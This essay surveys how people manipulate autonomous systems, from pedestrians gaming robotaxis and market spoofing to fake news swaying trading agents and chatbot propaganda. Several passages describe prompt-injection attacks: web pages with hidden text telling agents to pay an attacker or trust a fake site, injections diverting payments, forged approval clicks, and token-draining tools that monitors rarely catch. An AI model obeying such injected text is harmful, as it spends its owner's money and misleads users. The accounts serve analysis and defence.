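One possible answer is to make the car slightly less predictable. With the figures in the table, a car that refused to yield once in 100,000 encounters would raise the average loss from crossing to ten seconds, twice the loss from waiting. A manufacturer could hardly defend that policy after a death. Soni and Fox (2026) suggest in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that a milder penalty might be enough, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

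They tested this with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings. When the two were on course to collide, the vehicle chose between full and half speed every half second, using probabilities calculated from a version of the game with many rounds. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps so that they were proportionally slow. The volunteers became steadily more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. The model fitted best when it treated a collision as equivalent to a delay of only three seconds, which suggests that the volunteers were protecting their personal space more than their lives.

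The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor guide to real streets because the experimenter repeatedly adjusted the vehicle's starting position to keep the contest close. The vehicle also used the same strategy throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more assertive with one that always yielded.

Some evidence of that emerged by accident. A person sitting in the vehicle with a switch to cut the power had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said they had been deliberately testing this person and would have been less aggressive without the safety feature.

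### Cooperative machines and selfish people

People may also have fewer scruples about taking advantage of a machine. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* with games in which each point was worth two cents. In one, the first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player could then share, with 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

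Of the second players, 75% shared when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. Lower expectations of the AI don't explain the difference, since 83% predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. The AI's behaviour doesn't explain it either, because its choices followed the rates at which people had cooperated in the same game.

The gap was smaller in a game of chicken, where 69% of participants cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI. This difference only just passed a test for lower cooperation with machines. In a fourth game, where betraying a cooperative partner reduced a player's own earnings, cooperation was about as common with an AI (80%) as with a human (86%). Participants apparently wanted money and had no particular wish to beat a machine.

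These results don't apply directly to public streets. Participants were introduced to the AI without any mention of an owner who would lose money, whereas blocking a robotaxi can delay a visible passenger. Attitudes also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. A company that tests its robots in Tokyo could therefore be unprepared for how people treat them in San Francisco.

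### Pranks, blockades and vandalism

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz and a group of friends and strangers showed that a small crowd can disrupt a robotaxi service with ordinary ride requests. At dusk, 50 people gathered at a long dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered a Waymo at the same time, but nobody got in. SFist (2025) reported that each person paid a $5 no-show charge. According to Fortune (2026), the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning. Bedigan (2025) described the shutdown as limited to the immediate area.

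Walz called the prank a "DDOS", after distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers swamp a website with requests. Every order came from a real customer, and the group paid about $250 in total. A competitor or an extortionist could do the same for profit, although the company would have 50 accounts to investigate. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) had described a more dangerous hypothetical version, in which a criminal orders 1,000 pizzas from automated pizzerias to addresses around a hospital, and the delivery robots block the ambulances.

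Much of the violence against robots is cruder. Colledanchise's examples include hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that someone decapitated in Philadelphia in 2015, and a security robot that a group in San Francisco covered in barbecue sauce and wrapped in a tarpaulin. Anderson and Shumailov mention people in California and Arizona who slashed self-driving cars' tyres or threw rocks at them, and others who tipped delivery robots over and left them stranded. *REVIVE* (2026), a proposal for detecting vandalism of autonomous vehicles, cites the crowd that destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024 and a gang that sprayed graffiti on occupied Waymos that September.

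People interfere with robots for various reasons, several of which have nothing to do with money. Activists who put traffic cones on robotaxis in July 2023 were protesting (Fortune, 2023). *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of mobile rubbish bins, describes people who blocked a robot's camera to see what it would do. It also describes a man who became violent, and the researchers inferred from his words that he took the robots for surveillance devices. Anderson and Shumailov expected that delivery drivers afraid for their jobs might walk in front of the machines. A company that treats all of these people as vandals will miss the chance to win over those who could be persuaded by an explanation of what the camera is for.

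Robotaxi companies know who their customers are, so they can penalise riders in ways they cannot penalise a pedestrian who steps into the road. On 19 June 2026, young riders in Santa Monica hung out of the windows of a moving Waymo, which had no driver to tell them to sit down. *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026) reported the suspension. The following month, *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) described a robotaxi that delivered two teenagers to a California police department. This was misuse more than manipulation, but it shows that a company still has some control over people it can identify.

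### Trust as a way in

Attackers can also use robots to exploit people. They may rely on people letting familiar machines into a building, as in the scenario of the bomb in the cleaning robot. Colledanchise warns that someone could hide equipment in a hospital or office robot, for example to steal data from the wireless network.

If the door is locked, the attacker needs someone to open it. In a 2017 field experiment, a robot asked to be let into locked student housing. A resident can ask a human visitor who they have come to see and notice if the answer sounds nervous, but a robot gives no such sign, and an attacker can easily add a parcel or a company logo. In the study of mobile rubbish bins, some passers-by first looked around for the robots' owner. An attacker could pass this check by having an accomplice in a company jacket stand nearby.

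Friendly design may make the problem worse. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites earlier research in which people felt more empathy for robots with more human-like features, and notes that design affects people's willingness to mistreat them. Companies and attackers therefore both have good reason to build appealing robots, and Anderson and Shumailov predict that "assassin robots will be small and cute too". A design that discourages people from mistreating a robot may also make them more willing to let a malicious one into a building, though this is an inference from research on empathy, which is not the same as trust.

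Overtrust can also turn a false signal into a physical accident. Colledanchise points to "death by GPS", where drivers follow their navigation systems past road signs into remote areas and die before rescuers reach them. Those were ordinary system errors, but Humphreys's team deliberately caused the error that the yacht's crew saw.

### Deceptive driving

A malicious car can exploit another car's rules just as a pedestrian can, and with much worse consequences for the passengers. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) simulates a trap on a two-lane road. An automated car pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake and accelerates hard. If it has not passed the other car after four seconds, it brakes to drop back behind it. If it has not dropped back after another four seconds, it accelerates again.

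The attacker is the car being overtaken. It tries to match its victim's speed and position so that the victim cannot return to the right-hand lane. If it only copies the acceleration it has observed, it reacts too late and the victim escapes. If it uses the four-second rule to predict each switch, it can start adjusting a second beforehand. It then keeps the victim within six metres for 20 seconds, even though the victim can change its acceleration faster. In the simulation, an oncoming vehicle would arrive after those 20 seconds.

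The attacker doesn't have to hack the victim's software or falsify its sensors, which correctly report where the attacking car is. The assumption that this car is simply trying to reach its destination is false. The example therefore fits awkwardly with Fossa and colleagues' own definition of a deceived machine as one whose data an attacker has made diverge from reality.

The simulation shows that the trap is possible under favourable conditions. The targeted vehicle follows a rigid rule that Fossa and colleagues invented, and keeps repeating it even after it fails. If the timing varied, the attacker could not know it in advance, and a better planner would detect that the vehicle was being boxed in and keep braking. An attacker who had studied a real fleet might still find another predictable behaviour.

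### Supervisors and the thousandth confirmation

Operators often keep a human in reserve for situations that a machine can't handle, which works best when the human has time to react. Anderson and Shumailov argue that a remote operator might deal with a collision between a delivery robot and a pedestrian, but that even a safety driver inside a car reacts too slowly for suburban traffic. Leventi-Peetz (2023), in *Human Machine Interaction and Security in the Era of Modern Machine Learning*, similarly concludes that useful human intervention seems hardly possible in automated trading, where many fast algorithms react to one another.

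An AI agent can ask its user for approval before it sends a message or makes a payment. But nearly all such requests are harmless, so the user learns that reading them makes no difference.

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days. Spending ten seconds reading each request would take nearly 28 hours for every attack caught. Few people would keep this up, and someone who approves everything without looking provides no protection. The record will still show that a human agreed, which may help the company in a dispute.

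Now suppose the agent asks only about risky actions, such as payments to new recipients, which reduces its requests to two a day. If the malicious request is still among them, the user can catch it with 67 minutes of reading over the same 200 days. But an attacker who knows which actions need approval will look for a harmful one that doesn't, such as changing the account number of an existing recipient. Designers therefore have to choose which actions need approval by how much damage each could do, and include the steps that make a later action look routine.

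Approval also has to come from the user and refer to what the agent will really do. Software can forge the user's click, as researchers demonstrated on a browser assistant in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). A genuine click can also fail to protect the user when an injection hides its effects, because even a careful person will approve a harmful action if its description looks harmless.

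Tests can show whether supervisors are still paying attention. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst. The command centre mixed "bait tasks" with the real work, including images for which it already had the right answer. If a team member failed too many, the centre stopped trusting it and reinstalled the robot's software, retrained the AI or replaced the analyst. The abstract reports about 80% mission success under high attack rates, eight times the baseline, but the introduction gives 60% under frequent attacks.

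The analyst was simulated too, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond. Wan and colleagues were looking for compromised team members, but the same method could reveal someone who approves everything. An agent could occasionally present a fake payment request that the user should refuse, though too many fake requests would add to the fatigue they are meant to detect.

### Hand signs, number plates and training

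Anderson and Shumailov suggest an agreed hand sign that tells a robot to back off, perhaps with legal force. This would have helped Shumailov in Berkeley, and it avoids the difficult task of reading emotions from faces at a distance. But the robot could not authenticate the person making the sign. A thief could use it to force a delivery robot into an alley, as criminals do by moving cardboard boxes into a robot's path in one of Colledanchise's hypothetical cases. A safer version would let a person keep the robot away without letting them choose where it goes next.

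They also ask whether ground robots should carry number plates, backed by criminal penalties, so that people can report bad behaviour. In January 2021, the United States adopted similar rules for airborne drones, which require them to broadcast an identity and position. A plate makes an operator easier to hold responsible, but anyone can copy a painted number. It would help a resident at a locked door only if they could check it with the company on the spot, and most people in a hurry would probably not bother.

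Both ideas are untested proposals. Soni and Fox's small threats have been tried on real people, but only at very low speed and without an always-yielding vehicle for comparison. The bait tasks have worked only in simulation. Colledanchise recommends a timer that raises an alarm when a robot takes too long to reach its destination. This is cheap and would detect a robot trapped in an alley, but traffic jams would also set off the alarm.

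A company can train shop assistants never to read out a lid code, and can check from time to time that they refuse, but it cannot train everyone who walks past the robot. It therefore has to design the robot's rules on the assumption that some passers-by will be curious, angry or dishonest. Limiting how many cars the service sends to one dead end would probably do more to prevent the San Francisco prank than teaching people not to try it.

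## How do people profit by manipulating automated markets and services?

The 50 people who ordered Waymos to a dead-end street spent about $250 and earned nothing, but a similar trick can be lucrative against a program that buys, sells or sets prices. These programs react to signals such as the number of shares other traders want or a product's average rating. Someone can profit by faking a signal if doing so costs less than the program's reaction is worth to them.

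Suppose faking a signal costs *c*, works with probability *p* and earns *G* when it works. The faker also has a probability *q* of getting caught and paying a penalty *F*. On average, faking pays if

p · G > c + q · F

Automation tends to raise the left side, since the same fake may work repeatedly and on many copies of a program.

### Fake orders in a share market

An exchange publishes the orders that are waiting to trade, in a list called the order book. Suppose the highest bid is for 1,000 shares at $99.98 and the lowest offer is for 1,000 shares at $100.02. Many trading programs treat a surplus of buyers as a sign that the price will rise. A simple program might estimate the share's value by weighting each price by the number of shares on the other side:

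V = (bid price × shares offered + offer price × shares bid) / (shares offered + shares bid)

With 1,000 shares on each side, the estimate is $100.00. A trader adds a bid for 20,000 shares at $99.98, intending to cancel it. The estimate rises to (99.98 × 1,000 + 100.02 × 21,000) / 22,000, or about $100.018, although nobody has traded and nothing about the company has changed.

This is order spoofing, and the trader actually wants to sell. Suppose the 1,000 shares on offer at $100.02 are the trader's own. A program that had been waiting for a lower price may now buy them because it predicts that the price will rise. The trader then cancels the bid. Selling immediately would have brought only $99.98 a share, so the trader has made an extra $40. Doing this 500 times in a day would bring in an extra $20,000.

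The spoofer's risk is that someone accepts the fake bid. If the spoofer has to buy all 20,000 shares and the price then falls by ten cents, the loss is $2,000. With these figures, spoofing loses money if this happens in more than about one attempt in 50. Orders further from the current price are safer, and *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites research that found spoofing orders deep in the book. Such orders would not affect the simple formula above, which uses only the best bid and offer, but they can mislead programs that read more of the book. Spoofers often spread their orders over several price levels within milliseconds, according to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025).

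Honest traders often cancel orders, so one cancelled order is weak evidence of manipulation. Investigators look for a pattern, such as a trader repeatedly cancelling large bids just after selling through small offers. Intent to manipulate is even harder to establish when the trader is a program. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls on automated traders, cites an experiment in which a program discovered spoofing by trial and error.

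A program is harder to manipulate if it limits the weight it gives to displayed orders. If the program in the example counted at most 2,000 shares on each side, the fake bid would move its estimate only to about $100.007. The estimate would also respond less to a genuine buyer who wanted 20,000 shares.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close.

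The official report by the two US market regulators, published that September, began its account with a genuine sale. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading firms were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. As volume rose, the program sold faster. The fall in futures ended after the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

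In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program that kept large sell orders a few price levels above the market and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, those orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016 and gave up about $12.9 million. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

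Although Sarao was guilty, how much he contributed to the crash was disputed. The authorities argued that his orders put steady pressure on a market already nervous about Greek debt. But he had switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar orders on many other days without causing a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused it. Their case seems stronger. Sarao may have made the market slightly more fragile, but the fund manager's sale was real, about twenty times larger, and still going on when prices fell fastest.

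### False news and the programs that trade on it

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). Prices recovered within minutes after the report was denied. The hackers supported the Syrian government and apparently wanted attention, but anyone who had bet on a fall beforehand could have profited.

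A false report can have the same effect without an attacker. In October 2017, a technical error at Dow Jones Newswires released test headlines saying that Google would buy Apple for $9 billion, supposedly under the terms of Steve Jobs's will. Apple was worth about $800 billion at the time, yet its shares rose from about $156 to $158 before falling back. The speed of the rise suggests that trading programs bought on the headlines, although share prices alone cannot show who was buying.

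A language model can roughly estimate Apple's value, so it might have identified that headline as absurd, but a more plausible false story could still mislead it. This risk now matters to ordinary investors because brokers such as Robinhood have begun to let customers connect AI agents that trade for them.

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. They gave it price data and news for 15 US stocks and recorded whether it would buy, sell or do nothing. They then added a short false text and checked whether the action or the number of shares changed. False information changed the decision in 62% of runs on average, while text containing orders to the agent, as in prompt injection, changed it in only 14%. Without any false text, the decision did not change in any of 150 repeat runs. A false report that the chief executive had been arrested changed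 the decision for all 15 stocks every time. The agent's job was to trade on news, so it could act on such a report without breaking its rules.

The wording mattered as much as the claim. One item that had always worked never worked after Wang and Saxena removed a cue such as a named source or a "breaking" label. The agent's existing plans also mattered. A fake panel of technical indicators worked 91% of the time when the agent had intended to do nothing, but only 12% when it had intended to buy.

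False facts still worked 93% of the time with GPT-4o, a stronger model, and were no less effective against GPT-5. The success rate was 74% when several agents debated the decision, but fell to 9% when separate agents reported to a central one.

These results do not show that an attacker would make money. A successful attack typically led the agent to commit about $16,000, which would not noticeably move the price of a large company's shares. If 10,000 similar agents believed the same post, they would commit $160 million, but nobody has tested whether real agents read the same sources and react in the same way. The 62% also counts any change of decision, including some that would not have helped the attacker. In a separate set of tests based on particular kinds of event, 87% of the changes went in the intended direction.

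Other tests gave lower success rates or smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes an attack that generated fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Another attack altered one day's headlines with hidden text and non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones. It cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at worst.

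Restricting what a trading agent can do with news may limit the damage from fake stories. In *TradeTrap* (2025), an agent that had to follow a fixed procedure kept its returns steady under coordinated fake news, even though the false stories still influenced its decisions. A more adaptable agent had lower returns than it did with clean news.

### A trap for trading bots

Some trading programs exploit other traders and so become attractive targets themselves. On the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, anyone can see many transactions before they take effect. A "sandwich bot" looks for a customer who is about to buy a token and buys it first, which pushes up the price. The customer then buys at the higher price, and the bot sells. The scheme works only if the three trades happen in that order.

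In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who both studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made about $25 million in 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how. They placed eight bait transactions, which sandwich bots tried to exploit. The bots' trades went into a block, the batch in which Ethereum records transactions. A validator, a computer that adds blocks to the record, normally has to commit to a block by signing a summary of it before seeing its contents. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay, a server that holds the contents until the validator signs, did not check those fields and released the contents. The brothers could then substitute their own transactions. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot had exchanged $2.3 million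 for tokens worth $8.25.

Prosecutors called this a bait-and-switch fraud, while the defence argued it was a legitimate trading strategy. An industry group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), prepared a brief supporting an acquittal. The jury could not agree, so the trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, and there will be no retrial.

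Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields did not affect what the relay did, because the relay never read them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against this conduct. Toon (2026) writes in *Code is Law* that Clarke compared the case to the 2022 exploitation of the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets, where similar reasoning had led to the reversal of the charges.

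Because the relay checked none of the fields, its users lost $25 million, yet under the ruling they had no false statement that counted as fraud. A relay that had checked the fields would presumably have refused the summary, and nobody would have lost money. Clarke said that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws under which the brothers had not been charged.

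### What makes a shopping agent buy

An online seller may be able to influence a shopping agent without hacking anything. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. In thousands of trials, they shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then asked an AI agent to buy one. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agents bought must have come from them and not from the products' underlying quality.

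They summarised the results with a standard model of choice. Each product *j* gets a score *Uⱼ*, which adds up the effects of its price, position and other features, and the chance that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9, and raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The figures for doubled reviews follow from the model's published coefficients.

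| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agent saw reviews only as a number on the page, so a fake review that the shop failed to remove should have the same effect as a genuine one, though Allouah and colleagues did not test this directly. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, an extra tenth of a star would let a seller charge 67% more without losing sales, which gives a dishonest seller a strong reason to buy good reviews.

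Position had a large effect too. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 bought more often from the left-hand column, and Gemini from the right-hand half of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who had adapted to the old version could have suddenly lost sales. All three models are now out of date, and the exact biases in the table have probably changed.

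Sellers can also use AI to write product descriptions that appeal to AI buying agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the best one raised market share by 23.6 points.

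In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors, and some used prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. Three weaker models, including GPT-4o, were much easier to manipulate, and injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

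The source of the claim probably explains why these results differ from those in the mock shop, where ratings and labels had a strong effect. The better models gave less weight to what a business said about itself than to a rating or endorsement that appeared to come from the shop. If this explanation is right, a dishonest seller would gain more by corrupting the shop's ratings and endorsements than by writing a boastful description.

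The most effective way to win a sale in Microsoft's market was to respond first, which required no dishonesty. Agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast response gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a company could gain more from a faster server than from better food or lower prices. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

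### Agents that pay strangers

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two live websites that tried to exploit AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the first as fake documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

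When Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites with 26 different models, four of the models made the payment. The share of real agents that would pay may differ from this 15%, since some models have far more users than others and many agents have no means of payment. But such a page costs almost nothing to keep online, so the attacker can profit even if very few agents pay. A $3 charge is also small enough that an owner might let an agent pay it without asking for approval.

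The fake DeBank site misled two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only when they had no trusted reference for the genuine site. An agent's safety therefore depends on having a reliable way to check who it is dealing with.

Such checks can be weak. A business could join Microsoft's simulated market by supplying a name and a description, with no proof that it existed. This was reasonable for an experiment, but in a real market one seller could register a hundred slightly different restaurants and fill an agent's search results. Google's protocol for agent payments uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised. The signature can show that the customer approved a $3 purchase, but not that the licence key is real or that the seller is honest.

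### Running up the victim's bill

An attacker can also make an agent expensive to run. Companies usually pay for language models by the token, which is often a short word or part of one. Agents use outside tools, such as a weather service, and follow the instructions that come with them.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools so that they returned the correct answer only after the agent had called them several times and written a long sequence of numbers each time. In the most extreme case, a model produced 57,255 tokens per request instead of its usual 87, or 658 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, 10,000 requests would cost about $5,700 instead of $9.

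The 658-fold increase is so large partly because that model normally wrote very little. The smallest increase, about 65-fold, took another model from 1,298 tokens to 85,037, which would have led to a larger bill than the 658-fold increase. Both figures come from an emulator running simple tasks with a single tool. In one example from *OverServe* (2026), a tool that gave only truthful status reports led an agent to make 42 calls, an 8.4-fold increase. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about such attacks on agents in everyday use.

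The attack is hard to notice because the user still gets a correct answer. Monitors for suspicious behaviour detected it less than 3% of the time, probably because they were designed to find harmful content. A spending limit works better because it caps the loss, but it does not prevent the attack, which uses up whatever the limit allows.

The extra money goes to whoever runs the model, so the attacker has to profit another way. A competitor might use the attack to exhaust a rival's budget or slow its service, since the attack also cut the speed of other work on the same computers by about half. The owner of a tool that charges for each call would profit directly. In either case, the attacker must first persuade the victim to use the tool.

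### Drivers who create a shortage

Ride-hailing companies raise fares to attract more drivers when passengers outnumber available drivers. The software counts a driver as available if the driver's app is on. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised the fare. A minute or two later, the drivers switched their apps back on and accepted trips at the higher price.

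Each driver gave up only a minute or two of waiting time and might earn an extra $10 or more, paid by passengers. The trick needs cooperation because one driver who switches off alone creates no shortage. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson had described similar coordination among Uber drivers in London and New York in 2017. The drivers at the airport said they were responding to low pay, and Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed.

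The company could make the signal harder to fake by raising fares only after a shortage has lasted several minutes, or by ignoring drivers who switch off together and stay in the same car park. But a delay would also slow the system's response to a real shortage.

### Where optimisation ends

A clear product description that happens to suit an AI agent is unobjectionable. Falsehood is the most obvious limit, since a restaurant that invents an award deceives the customer whether a person or a program reads the claim. Concealment is another warning sign, because text that only machines can see, like the payment instructions on the fake documentation page, usually has a purpose the agent's owner would reject.

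Neither test covers every case. A spoofer's bid is visible to everyone, and another trader could accept it. The drivers at the airport really had switched off their apps. In both cases, someone arranged the facts so that the software would draw a false conclusion. A more general test is whether the signal would still persuade the program's owner if the owner knew how it had come about. An investor would ignore a bid for 20,000 shares if they knew the trader was about to cancel it, and a passenger would not accept that there was a shortage if they knew the missing drivers were sitting in the car park.

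Under this test, an honest description rewritten to suit an AI agent is usually legitimate, since knowing who wrote it would not make it less true. It becomes harder to defend if the wording works only because of a quirk in one model and leads the agent to buy something worse. The customer then loses out even though the seller has not lied, as also happens with the restaurant that wins an order by replying first. In both cases the flaw is mainly in the agent, and its developer can fix it more easily than a regulator, who would have to decide which true statements sellers may make.

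## How are autonomous systems exploited for political ends?

A government can plant articles so that a chatbot repeats its account of a war, much as a dishonest seller can plant fake reviews so that a shopping agent recommends a product. Political success is much harder to measure, because there is no purchase to show whether anyone changed their mind or vote.

Planting material is one way to exploit an autonomous system. An owner or a state can also alter the system from inside, a supplier can keep the ability to switch it off, and a crowd or a network of fake accounts can overload or mislead it.

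### Propaganda written for chatbots

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or through live search. Training data, much of it from the web, shapes the model's weights. After training, nobody can easily trace an answer to particular documents, and removing their influence may require retraining the model. With live search, the chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input. A planted page can affect answers as soon as the search engine indexes it, but the answer may cite the page, and the chatbot's operator can block the site.

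The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* put its size at 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, refuted them in 48.2% and reached no clear verdict in 18.2%. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network targets chatbots more than human readers. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, pointed out that the sites have almost no human readers, which makes this conclusion plausible. But the network's operators may also publish so many articles to justify their budgets.

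Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the same idea a month later on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

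The team blamed data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, because of the pattern of citations. Three of the questions concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had refuted, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from answers to the ten narrower questions, five of which were NewsGuard's. For a question about an obscure story of a biological laboratory in Armenia, the search engine returns the propaganda because almost nothing else matches.

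This is good evidence of how the citations arise but weaker evidence that nobody is manipulating the chatbots, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin news of every kind, whereas someone targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes everything will also fill the voids, with little extra effort. Riddle likewise argued that the two sets of findings are compatible.

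Later audits differ widely, mostly because they asked different questions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos checked answers from five models against claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only topics that mainstream media had ignored. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 questions that a program generated from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

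| Audit | Questions | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 450 | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, most of them narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 256 | About 70% |
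| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary news |

GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot went on to question it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 20%. Excluding these answers lowers the repetition rates to about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Answers to the same question also varied. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, it sometimes found no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

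Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide to what most people see, because their questions were far more numerous and varied. GDI's figure shows how chatbots answer questions that fall into a void. If one question in 500 fell into a void, and chatbots repeated the claim 70% of the time, about one answer in 700 would repeat a claim because of a void. The true share of questions that fall into voids is unknown, because AI companies publish little about what users ask. A propagandist could also raise that share by spreading a rumour on social media that people then ask chatbots about.

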